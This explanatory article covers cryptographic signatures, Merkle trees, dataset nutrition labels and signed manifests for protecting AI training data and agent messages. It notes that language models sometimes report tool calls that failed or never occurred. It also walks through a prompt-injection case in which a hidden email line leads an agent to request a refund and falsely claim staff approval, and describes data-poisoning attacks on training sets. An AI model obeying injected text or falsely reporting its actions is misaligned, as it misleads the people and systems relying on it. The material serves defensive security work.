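# Data provenance and cryptographic signing for AI training data and agent messages

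## What a digital signature can and cannot establish

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute from a piece of data, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Signatures have long protected email, bank transfers and software downloads. Since the early 2020s, researchers, companies and security agencies have proposed using provenance records and signatures to protect AI systems. Publishers would sign the datasets that models learn from, and AI agents would sign the messages they send one another. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and exchanges messages with other programs.

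Suppose a team downloads a set of labelled photographs to train a face-recognition login. If an attacker has tampered with the photographs, the system may let a stranger log in as an employee. The risk is realistic because people copy training data widely and, as Stokes, England and Kane observed in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021), rarely authenticate it with more than a checksum on a website. The team needs to know whether its files match what the publisher released, and whether the publisher is who the website says it is. It would also like to know where the photographs came from, whether the publisher had the right to share them, and whether the labels are correct.

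*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent A that asks an agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A adds that Alice, a staff member, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from the company's server. Before paying, B needs to know whether A sent the request, whether anyone changed the amount on the way, whether A is allowed to request refunds, and whether Alice approved anything.

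Two protocols already standardise much of this traffic. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) defines how agents find each other, exchange messages and manage long-running tasks. Microsoft (2026) describes version 1.0 as the protocol's first stable release. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data sources. Neither protocol lets B check what A says it did without relying on A.

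### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) requires that nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash. Changing one pixel in one photograph changes the hash of the whole dataset, so the team can hash its download and compare the result with the hash the publisher posted.

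A hash doesn't show who published a dataset, though, because anyone can compute one. An attacker who can replace the dataset on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The publisher first generates a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. In most schemes, the remaining steps are as follows.

1. The publisher computes the hash of the data, *h* = H(*M*).
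2. It combines the hash with its private key to make the signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *h*).
3. It sends out the data *M* together with *s*.
4. The receiver computes H(*M*) from its own copy and runs Verify(public key, H(*M*), *s*), which returns "valid" or "invalid".

Cryptographers design digital signature schemes so that nobody without the private key can make a valid signature on a message the key's holder has not signed. The 2023 US standard approves three families of schemes (RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA), but NIST does not expect any of them to withstand attack by a large quantum computer. Two more US standards, published in August 2024, specify signature schemes designed to withstand such an attack.

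A "valid" result means that someone who held the private key signed exactly these bytes. NIST's *Digital Signatures* page lists two assurances: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards. The mathematics alone cannot establish the first, because it doesn't show whose key was used. The standard therefore separates *verification*, the calculation in step 4, from *validation*, which also requires evidence about whose key it is. Without that evidence, as NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

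The usual evidence of who owns a public key is a certificate, a file that contains the key and its owner's name and is signed by a certification authority. The authority, an organisation the receiver already trusts, checks the owner's identity. It should also make the owner prove that they hold the matching private key. Otherwise, a fraudster can register someone else's public key under his own name and claim to be the source of that person's signed messages.

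A signature's guarantees depend on the private key staying secret. A thief who copies the publisher's key can sign a doctored dataset, and it will pass the receiver's check just as the real one would. A product that follows the standard can still be insecure, because the software that holds the key may be badly written.

### Why both sides need identical bytes

Hashing works on bytes, and two programs can write the same information in different bytes. Consider two ways of writing the refund (in cents) in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data:

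`{"order": 81, "amount": 12000}`

`{"amount":12000,"order":81}`

Two copies of a request can have the same meaning but differ in spacing or field order. Their hashes then differ, so a signature on one fails against the other. Programs avoid this with a canonical encoding, a set of rules that leaves only one way to write each value. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, removes spaces between elements, sorts the field names, fixes the format of text and numbers, and encodes the result in one character set. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. The sender applies these rules before signing, and the receiver does the same before checking the signature.

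JSON numbers under this scheme are precise to only about 16 significant digits, so 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333, and two numbers that differ only in later digits can produce the same bytes. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing longer numbers as text.

Two programs can interpret the same signed bytes differently. Ghosh found web addresses that a browser and a generic parser read as pointing to different hosts, and a number, 1e400, that one JSON reader treats as infinity and another rejects. If one program checks a signed message and another acts on it, a sender can exploit these differences without tampering with the signature.

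### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A training dataset may hold millions of files, and a receiver may want to check only one. A Merkle tree makes that cheap. Suppose there are four files. The publisher hashes each to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, then hashes the pairs:

*g* = H(*a*, *b*), *h* = H(*c*, *d*), *k* = H(*g*, *h*)

The last value, *k*, is the Merkle root, and signing it commits the publisher to every file. To show that the fourth file belongs to the set, the publisher supplies only *c* and *g*. The receiver hashes the file to get *d*, combines it with *c* to get *h*, combines that with *g*, and compares the result with the signed root. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of files, so showing that one file belongs to a set of a million takes about 20. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also puts one marker byte in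 front of files and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a file.

The same structure supports a transparency log, a shared record that an operator can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. Suppose the four files are log entries and the operator adds three more. The new root is H(*k*, *l*), where *l* covers the three new entries. Anyone who kept the old root *k* can ask for *l*, compute H(*k*, *l*) and compare it with the new root. If the operator had changed an old entry, the two values would not match.

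Laurie and colleagues designed their log because a certificate authority can issue a website's certificate to the wrong party. The log doesn't prevent this, but it lets website owners see certificates they never requested and have them revoked. A dishonest log operator can show different histories to different people, so the designers still treat each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is to have independent witnesses countersign a root only if it is consistent with every earlier root they have seen.

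*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from certificates to any signed statement about a product. The log service checks the signature, records the statement and returns a receipt. The paper acknowledges that issuers can make false statements, by accident or on purpose, and that registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. The log makes issuers accountable because they cannot later hide or destroy the statement.

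### Five properties that are easy to confuse

The questions that the team and agent B need to answer fall under five headings. A valid signature bears on each of them differently.

| Property | The dataset | The refund request | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Are these the bytes the publisher signed? | Has anyone changed the amount since A signed? | Settles it |
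| Authenticity | Does the dataset come from the named publisher? | Did A send the request? | Settles it, if the receiver knows whose key it is and the key is still secret |
| Provenance | Where did the photographs come from, and who edited them? | Which emails, tools and other agents lie behind the request? | Identifies who vouches for the recorded history |
| Authority | Did the publisher have the right to release them? | May A ask for a refund of this size? | Nothing, unless it sits on a grant from someone entitled to give one |
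| Truth | Do the labels match the faces? | Did Alice approve the refund? | Nothing |

Writing on AI security often conflates the authenticity and integrity of data with its accuracy or trustworthiness. Stokes and colleagues propose signing datasets, software and models, and state that authenticating them "ensures the veracity of the final results". Authentication shows only that the components are the ones their makers signed. A model trained on authentic but mislabelled photographs will still give wrong answers. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly with other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, borrows a definition of data integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance and lineage. This treats integrity, provenance and trust as one property. The definition also gives a narrower sense for data in transit,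 that nobody has unexpectedly changed it. A signature can test integrity only in this narrower sense.

NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025) covers signed metadata attached to a photograph or other file. It states that the metadata alone "does not allow a consumer to determine" whether the content is "true", and explains that the metadata amounts to claims by whoever signed it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), which describes a format for signed digital documents such as licences and diplomas, likewise warns that being able to verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true. The format has since become a web standard, according to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025).

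### Where the properties come apart

In the simplest case, an agent correctly signs a false statement. Agent A may send agent B the signed message "Alice approved this refund" when she did not. The signature is valid, and the message comes from A and arrives unchanged. In Ghosh's words, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." By the time B learns that the claim is false, the refund has already been paid, but B can use the signature as evidence to show a third party that A's key signed the claim, so A's operator cannot easily disown it.

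A valid signature on a dataset shows that the data has not changed since it was signed, but an honest signer can still sign poisoned data. Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants, and a hash can reveal it only if it happens after the data is hashed. For example, many image datasets are lists of web addresses. If an attacker buys an expired address on the list and swaps the picture after the curator has hashed it, the new picture won't match the hash and the downloader can discard it. If the attacker instead edits an encyclopedia page shortly before the publisher takes a snapshot, the publisher hashes and signs the poisoned page along with everything else.

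Unsigned content can also be true. A photograph may show exactly what happened even though the photographer left out her name for her own safety or used a camera that could not sign. The NSA's sheet on content credentials advises that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, and warns that wide adoption could lead the public to think it does. A payments agent may still sensibly refuse every unsigned request, because a mistaken refund costs more than a delayed one, but a refusal under this policy is not evidence that the request was false.

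The hardest case for a receiver is a genuine message from an agent that someone has deceived. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Suppose a customer's email to agent A contains a hidden line telling it to request a refund and report that Alice has approved it. A does so and signs the request with its own key. If A has standing permission to request refunds of this size, then integrity, authenticity and authority all hold, but the claim about Alice is still false. False claims can also arise without an attacker, because language models sometimes report the result of a tool call that failed or never took place. If the receiving agent, B, accepts a false claim, signs it and passes it on, the next agent receives the same claim with a second valid signature.

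The signatures are also a poor guide to who is accountable. Someone who uses them to trace the loss will arrive at agent A and the company that runs it, because the person who wrote the email signed nothing.

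## Data nutrition labels and the limits of written provenance

A label is a written description of a dataset, model or agent for people to read. A label for the face photographs in the earlier example might give the number of pictures, the year and country in which they were taken, the licence, and a warning that few of the people are over 60. A signed manifest is a file for software to read. It contains the hashes of the photographs, details such as the licence, and the publisher's signature. The team can check its copy of the photographs against the manifest, but if it has only the label, it must decide whether to believe the description.

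The best-known dataset label was originally designed to help people choose data, without attackers in mind. Since then, researchers have proposed signing such labels, and lawmakers have required some kinds of training-data description.

### The Dataset Nutrition Label

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) bases its label on the Nutrition Facts panel on American food. The label is meant to get model builders to examine a dataset before training on it, because repairs cost more once a model is in use. In the paper's small survey, 47% of respondents said they analysed data in some way before building a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for doing so.

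Their prototype had seven modules.

| Module | Contents | Who or what fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, release date, collection period, share of missing cells | Mostly the label's author |
| Provenance | Source, contact details, version history | The label's author |
| Variables | A description of each column | The label's author |
| Statistics | Simple statistics for each column | Software |
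| Pair plots | How two chosen columns relate | Software |
| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | Software, with help from a specialist |
| Ground truth correlations | Correlations with a reference dataset, such as a census | Software, once the author has chosen the reference |

Only the metadata module is compulsory, so a complete label can leave out provenance altogether.

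Holland and colleagues tried the design on a database of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals, which the newsroom ProPublica had compiled. They compared it with the 2010 census and found that payments were slightly higher in postcodes with more white residents and slightly lower in rural ones. Anyone with the two datasets can repeat that calculation. Readers can't check the provenance module in the same way, because it shows only what the label's author typed in.

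Practitioners who tried the first label told its makers, by then a non-profit called the Data Nutrition Project, that one static page could not suit every use of a dataset. The makers therefore designed a second version, described in *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), in which the reader picks an intended use and sees the alerts relevant to it. The colour of an alert shows whether there is a known remedy. Missing data is red because nobody can restore it, a licence restriction is yellow because the user can comply with it, and background information is green because it needs no remedy. Nine badges show at a glance facts such as whether the data describes people and who paid for it. According to the Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, whoever creates the label is responsible for finding the problems that deserve an alert,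 so a problem the creator misses gets no alert.

A third version followed in 2022. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* lists its four panes: one about the label, one for metadata, a matrix of suitable and unsuitable uses, and "inference risks". Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, used it for SLICE-3D, a public collection of over 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven clinics. They answered about 60 standard questions using the dataset's published description, its hosting page and letters from its curators. Two dermatologists reviewed the answers, the team revised them, and the Data Nutrition Project approved the result. Green now meant "safe", yellow "risky" and grey "unknown", so readers used to the older colours could misread them.

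The SLICE-3D label is useful to someone choosing data. It lists several limitations of the dataset, which doesn't record skin tone, leaves out some rare cancers, and has images less sharp than those from a modern phone. A developer who reads it may decide against using the data for patients with darker skin. But the dermatologists reviewed answers about the dataset, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed a few hundred images that an attacker had altered.

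### Datasheets, cards, FactSheets and bills of materials

Several other documents serve a similar purpose. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a longer questionnaire that a dataset's creators answer about its origin, contents, biases and recommended uses. Many of the nutrition label's questions come from the datasheet. A dataset card is the introductory page of a dataset on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The uploader writes it, usually as free text with a few machine-readable fields, such as licence and language.

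Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, applied the idea to finished AI services, each of which may combine many models and datasets. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, often after running the tests itself. A FactSheet would be voluntary at first. The supplier could add test results but never remove them, and would issue a new version whenever the service changed.

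A machine-learning bill of materials lists the models and datasets that went into a system, ideally with versions and hashes. It adapts the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an executive order and government purchasing rules made the software version a practical requirement in the United States. Of all these documents, the bill of materials has the clearest security use. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with accurate inventories can search them for every product that depends on it. A company with only descriptive labels may have to ask each team what datasets they remember using.

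### The case for labels as a security measure

If labels are to protect a model from bad data, four things have to hold:

1. The author knows where the data came from and what is wrong with it.
2. The author reports this truthfully.
3. The label stays attached to the version it describes.
4. The reader acts on it.

If all four hold, a team can avoid data of doubtful origin and an attacker has fewer ways to attack. There is evidence on each, and the most detailed evidence is about what authors know.

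### What authors know about their own data

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. They found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time.

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) covers 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The sample includes all such papers from 2021 and 2022, and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023. In 136 of the papers (57%), the authors used data that someone else had already generated, and it was often unclear whether they had downloaded or scraped it, or how they had filtered it. Authors who collected their own data generally described the process in detail.

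Wu and colleagues found datasheets for 48% of the papers from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. The true rates may be higher, since they counted only datasheets submitted with the papers. They found no explicit licence for 36 of the papers, even after checking the supplements and hosting sites. They recorded whether the documents existed but not whether they were accurate.

An author can also state a licence correctly and still mislead the reader, because the data's sources may carry stricter terms. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, measured how often this happens. Their AI agent, AutoCompliance, searches the web for a dataset's licence and sources, then does the same for each source until it finds no more. They started from 3,612 datasets, of which 3,000 were the most downloaded on Hugging Face and 612 came from the Data Provenance Initiative's collection.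 The search led to 17,429 distinct items, including datasets, AI models, software and websites. The longest chain of sources had 16 steps.

The agent scored each item from 1 (most risky) to 5 (least risky) on legal criteria such as the right to modify the data. If *R<sub>c</sub>*(*e*) is the score of item *e* on criterion *c*, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight of that criterion, the item's own score is

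*R*(*e*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *w<sub>c</sub>* *R<sub>c</sub>*(*e*)

The score that takes account of its sources is

*R*<sub>agg</sub>(*e*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *w<sub>c</sub>* min<sub>d ∈ D(e)</sub> *R<sub>c</sub>*(*d*)

where *D*(*e*) contains the item and everything upstream of it. A dataset that scores 5 for the right to modify it therefore drops to 2 on that criterion if one of its sources scores 2.

Kim and colleagues found 2,852 datasets that were fit for commercial use judging by their own licences. When they included the datasets' sources, 605 (21%) were left. One of the datasets ruled out was UltraFeedback, a text dataset released under the permissive MIT licence. Its sources include GPT-4, whose terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Including these sources moved UltraFeedback from a low-risk class to the highest-risk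 one.

The figure of 605 comes from a cautious scoring rule, and no court has ruled on these datasets. The rule takes the worst score anywhere upstream and treats scraped web pages as high risk, although the law on training with them was still unsettled. The agent also makes mistakes. On a test of 216 datasets, its lists of sources overlapped by an average of 81% with a reference list that five legal experts had agreed on. Lawyers working alone scored 64% and took about 40 minutes per dataset, compared with 53 seconds for the agent. Even if the exact count is wrong, the gap is large enough to show that a publisher's licence is weak evidence of what its sources allow.

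Labels let authors admit what they don't know. The grey "unknown" on the SLICE-3D label is a real warning, and a cautious team that sees it can choose another dataset. Kim and colleagues could find licence terms for only 8,072 of their 17,429 items, mostly because nobody had published terms for the rest, and a label that included this would help. But authors can only admit gaps they have noticed, and a curator whose data someone has secretly poisoned has no reason to write "unknown".

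### Honesty, versions and readers

Publishers have reasons to describe their data favorably. Chmielinski and colleagues list "ethics-washing" as one way their label could fail, since someone might use it to make a dataset with known problems look respectable. Arnold and colleagues worry that suppliers would choose flattering test conditions, and want standard tests that customers can repeat. For high-stakes services they foresee independent certification, which the United States already requires for children's toys.

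Outside review helps against exaggeration, but a reviewer can only check what the publisher makes available. The Data Nutrition Project offers to build certified labels for private datasets, and has said it is still refining its process for validating labels. Deliberate attackers are harder to catch. Someone who publishes a poisoned dataset wants people to use it and will probably write an excellent label, so a complete label is poor evidence that a dataset is safe.

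Keeping the label with the right version is easier. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 44 papers put their data on a personal or laboratory website and 32 used Google Drive, and such sites have no field for version information. An owner, or a thief with the owner's password, can replace the files and leave the old description in place. Chmielinski and colleagues date each label and argue that most of its content stays valid as long as the dataset's structure and uses stay the same. That is reasonable for a warning about missing age groups, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can change a few hundred rows without adding a column. Writing the dataset's hash into the label solves the problem if the reader computes the hash of their copy and compares the two.

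Even a correct label does nothing if people ignore it. Holland and colleagues were encouraged by surveys of food labels, which found that more than 80% of American consumers looked at the Nutrition Facts panel and about a third had stopped buying a product because of it. They also cited tests of a similar label for privacy policies, which helped people find information faster and more accurately. But engineers under deadline may respond differently from shoppers, and nobody has shown the same effect for datasets. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on the label, describe its effect on dataset choice and model performance as "underexplored".

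A company could instead program its training system to reject any dataset that has no licence or has a high-risk mark, so that a hurried engineer couldn't overlook the warning. But then the second condition matters even more, because the program will accept "licence: MIT" without checking whether the publisher had the right to grant that licence.

### Labels required by law

Two laws now require developers to publish something like a label for their training data. One is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of what they trained on. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), this requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, shortly after the EU released a mandatory template, and providers then had a year before enforcement.

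That year is over, and since August 2, 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

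Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to post a summary of the training data online. The summary must give the sources or owners of the datasets and say when the data was collected. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.

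Both laws strengthen the incentive to be honest, because a false summary can bring legal trouble, but they do less for security. Neither requires hashes or a signature, so an outsider can't test whether a summary matches the files the developer used. The required detail is also too coarse. In the EU template, providers list the main web domains they scraped, but someone looking for poisoned data needs to know which pages they took and when. Copyright holders are better served, since a newspaper may need only a domain name to know that it has a complaint to make.

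### A signed label with a false collection date

Wasi and colleagues want AI systems to carry nutrition labels that software can read and publishers sign. Their sample label, for a fictional tool that screens job applicants, names the issuer, the sources and licences of the training data, known gaps, and two methods used to look for poisoned data. It gives no results for either method. They acknowledge that a publisher could sign results it had obtained on a convenient sample.

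A signed label for a dataset can be just as misleading. Suppose a company sells the face photographs with this one:

`{"dataset": "Office Faces", "version": "1.2", "collected": "2025-03 to 2025-06", "images": 40000, "merkle_root": "9f2c...", "issuer": "Example Imaging Ltd"}`

The date is false. The company bought the pictures from a bankrupt firm that took them in 2016 for staff badges, and it wrote 2025 to make them look recent. It signs the label, and the team building the login system finds the signature valid.

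The team can now detect whether a reseller has changed the date or swapped a picture. If the company's claim turns out to be false, the team can hold the company accountable for it, even if the company has since issued a corrected label.

The pictures are still from 2016. The people in them have aged, which may make the login less accurate, and they never agreed to let their badge photos be used for training. If the bankrupt firm had lied about the date and the company had believed it, the company would have signed the same label in good faith, so the team can't tell from the signature whether the date is true.

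A trusted timestamp would not help much either. If a transparency log recorded the label in July 2025, the record would show that the Merkle root existed by then, which would be true whether the photographs were old or new. The log would expose the lie only if someone had also recorded the same root earlier, say in 2019. Saving every picture again at a slightly different quality would change all the hashes, so the roots would no longer match. Cameras that sign each picture as they take it, as the C2PA standard for media provenance allows, would give better evidence, but the firm's cameras in 2016 did not sign their pictures.

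To address false claims, Wasi and colleagues propose that independent auditors repeat the publisher's tests on data with the same hashes. This would catch an invented accuracy score, because an auditor can recalculate it. But an auditor can't reliably calculate from the pictures when they were taken, and would need the photographer's invoices or the staff's consent forms to check the date.

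## Signed manifests for training data

The label with the false collection date also contained a Merkle root, which the team could use to check its copy of the photographs. This kind of check is the main purpose of a signed manifest, a single file of hashes and metadata (details such as the owner, format and sources) that the publisher signs.

Signing the two together prevents a simple fraud. Suppose the publisher signed only the metadata, "Office Faces, version 1.2, licensed for commercial use". An attacker could copy that statement and attach it to different photographs, and the signature would still be valid. A manifest includes the hash of the data in what the publisher signs:

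*s* = Sign(private key, H(metadata, H(data)))

If someone changes a photograph, it no longer matches the hash in the manifest, and if someone edits the metadata or the hash, the signature check fails. Engineers call this binding the metadata to the data.

### VAMP, a design from Microsoft

Stokes and colleagues proposed VAMP, a system for signing training data. They adapted it from AMP, an earlier Microsoft system for authenticating photographs, video and audio, and built it as a web service on Microsoft's cloud.

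1. The dataset's creator writes a manifest. The main fields are an identifier, the address of a master copy, the file format, a copyright notice, the identifiers of any manifests that the data derives from, and the hashes.
2. The creator hashes the data and its labels. For a small dataset, one "static" hash covers everything. For a large one, the creator cuts the file into chunks and hashes each, so that several processors can later check chunks at the same time.
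3. The creator signs the manifest, using a key with an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use.
4. The creator embeds the manifest in the dataset file or keeps it separate ("detached"). A detached manifest can sit in the same folder, so that `training.csv` has a companion called `training.csv.man`, or in an online database, or both.
5. When a manifest reaches the online service, the service writes it, or just its hash, to a ledger and returns a receipt. The receipt lets others confirm the entry without querying the ledger.
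6. Before training, the team verifies the signature, hashes its own copy of the data and compares the results. It does the same for the training software.
7. After training, the team signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of the datasets. Anyone who later runs the model can check it in the same way.

Embedding the manifest in the data file keeps the two together. But many datasets are text files in custom formats, and a manifest at the top of the file could break existing training programs. Older datasets therefore need detached manifests.

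The ledger adds evidence about time by preserving the order in which publishers submitted their manifests. A signer's own timestamp is weaker evidence, because the signer can set their computer's clock to any date.

The pointers in step 7 can form a long chain. Suppose the team started from a model that another company had trained on public photographs, then trained it further on Office Faces. The new model's manifest points to the manifests of the older model and of Office Faces, and the older model's manifest points to the public photographs. If the public photographs turn out to be poisoned, the team can follow the pointers and learn that its own model is at risk. However, the pointers are only the model maker's claims, and proving that a model was trained on the listed data takes other methods.

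### What VAMP takes for granted

In an early version of their paper, Stokes and colleagues set out a threat model, which defines the attacks a system should resist and the parties it relies on. They expect attackers to tamper with datasets, open-source code and trained models as these pass from one user to another. They assume that all of the following are secure:

- the VAMP service, its database of manifests and its software tools
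- the operating system of every computer in VAMP's infrastructure
- the ledger and the protected hardware it runs on
- the certificate authorities and the hash functions.

They call these assumptions reasonable because they designed and run VAMP with security as the main concern. That is a fair argument for the service, but not for certificate authorities, which other organisations run and which have certified the wrong party before.

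Verification also depends on the security of the team's computers. The team would usually verify a dataset once, before training starts, so an attacker who can write to the team's disk could swap the photographs after the check and before the training program reads them.

The list of trusted parties leaves out the dataset's creator, although the scheme depends on the creator signing good data. Stokes and colleagues describe VAMP as a way to prevent poisoning, but in the conclusion of the early version they limit the benefit to "one class of data poisoning attacks". They did not report testing VAMP against an attack.

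### C2PA's version for machine learning

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed the standard that lets cameras sign photographs. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and applies the manifest format that C2PA developed for media to machine learning. C2PA calls a signed manifest a Content Credential, and calls anything that went into making a file an ingredient.

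| Situation | What the publisher does |
|---|---|
| The dataset is one text or binary file | Stores the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file that gives the dataset's address |
| The dataset has many files | Signs one top-level manifest with each file as an ingredient, or with a list of file addresses and hashes |
| The dataset comes as a compressed archive | Lists the archive as an ingredient of the unpacked dataset |
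| A developer trains an existing model further | Lists the older model and the new dataset as ingredients of the new model |

C2PA calls the list of addresses and hashes a collection data hash and recommends it for training data because it is simple and efficient, even for collections of millions of files.

Developers usually split a dataset into partitions, one to train the model and others to test it. A dishonest developer could move the hardest faces out of the test partition to make the login system look more accurate, without altering any pictures. C2PA therefore suggests separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation partitions. A customer with access to the files can then see which partition each picture was in and use statistics to judge whether the developer picked the test pictures selectively. VAMP handles such splits more loosely, by letting a publisher declare that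 it believes two datasets are related.

C2PA warns in its core specification that a collection data hash need not list every file in a folder, so an attacker can add files without breaking the signature. Suppose the manifest lists 40,000 face photographs and an attacker adds 50 more to the folder. All 40,000 hashes still match, and if the training program reads every file it finds, it will learn from the extra 50 as well. The team can prevent this by loading only the listed files.

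C2PA revises this specification often. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added a way to embed manifests in unstructured text files. Some text datasets might therefore not need a sidecar file, although the training program would have to skip the manifest when reading the data. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), which already refers to version 2.4, explains how the credential of an AI-generated picture can point to the dataset used to train the model, using the dataset's hashes. If an ingredient has no manifest of its own, the checking software records its provenance as unknown rather than reporting a failure.

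### A Merkle tree with eight records

A list of hashes grows with the dataset. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so the list for a million records takes up 32 megabytes. The Merkle root for the same records takes up only 32 bytes.

A small example shows what happens to the root when someone changes a label. Take eight of the face photographs, each with the label "employee" (1) or "visitor" (2). Records 3, 6 and 8 show visitors. To keep the arithmetic short, replace SHA-256 with a toy hash in which H(*x*, *y*) is the last two digits of 37*x* + 59*y*. The hash of each record combines its number with its label. For record 6, 37 × 6 + 59 × 2 = 340, so the hash is 40. (A real tree would also include the hash of the photograph.)

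An attacker now changes the label of record 6 to "employee", so that the login system will let this visitor in.

| Level of the tree | Original labels | Record 6 changed |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 96, 33, 29, 07, 44, 40, 18, 14 | 96, 33, 29, 07, 44, **81**, 18, 14 |
| Pairs | 99, 86, 88, 92 | 99, 86, **07**, 92 |
| Groups of four | 37, 84 | 37, **87** |
| Root | 25 | **02** |

Only four of the 15 hashes change, but one is the root. The publisher signed a root of 25 and the team computes 02, so the team stops. If the publisher also supplies the hashes inside the tree, the team can find the altered record quickly by comparing hashes from the root down. The hashes differ for the second group of four records, then for the first pair in that group, then for record 6.

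Someone who wants to check only record 6 needs three hashes from the publisher: 44 for record 5, 92 for records 7 and 8, and 37 for records 1 to 4. They compute

H(44, 40) = 88, H(88, 92) = 84, H(37, 84) = 25

and compare the result with the signed root.

With SHA-256, proving that one record is in a set of a million requires 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. Such a proof is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether one person's photograph was in the set. It saves little work for a team that trains on all the data, because the team has to hash every record anyway.

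The toy hash offers no security. It has only 100 possible values, compared with 2<sup>256</sup> for SHA-256, so an attacker could quickly find a false record with the same hash as the real one.

### A signed pipeline for vehicle sounds

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, built a Merkle check into a program that trains a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound. The data consists of about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, including about 260 of trucks. Dahme first simulated an attacker who could write to unsigned files by relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars. Over three training runs, the resulting models mistook an average of 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

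The damage barely shows in the overall score because trucks are rare. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying every member of it can lower overall accuracy by at most β, which is about three percentage points for trucks.

In Dahme's defence, each stage of the pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. The program turns each recording into an image of its sound frequencies, which the network learns from, and then computes one hash per record:

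ℓ<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(id<sub>i</sub> ‖ y<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i</sub><sup>wav</sup> ‖ h<sub>i</sub><sup>feat</sup>)

In this formula, id is the record's identifier, y is its label, the two h values are the hashes of the recording and the image, and ‖ joins values end to end. These hashes form the bottom row of a Merkle tree. The program signs the manifest with ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The training program recomputes the tree's root before it loads any data. If the manifest has poisoned labels, the training program stops and reports a mismatch.

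An implementation of this formula needs fixed-length identifiers and labels, or a separator between them. Otherwise record 12 with label 3 and record 1 with label 23 both begin with "123", and an attacker may be able to swap one for the other.

The pipeline shows that a developer can build such a check, but Dahme gives no figures for its computing time or storage. A class with thousands of examples would probably be harder to attack, since the 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in the largest attack, although the training set had only about 182.

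Dahme notes that scoring each type of vehicle separately also reveals this attack, because the model gets nearly every truck wrong. That check is simpler, but the signed root stops the altered labels before they reach the model. The signed root works only if the labels were right when the program computed it.

### What security agencies recommend

The joint guidance that NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies issued in May 2025 recommends many of the same measures to organisations that use AI:

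- Sign the original version of a dataset, and have whoever changes it sign the revision.
- Keep a signed, append-only database of where the data came from and how it has changed.
- Use signature schemes that resist quantum computers.
- Sign a dataset on receiving it, and check the database's certificate at every training run. If the check fails, stop training and audit the whole database.
- Consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free of known compromised data.

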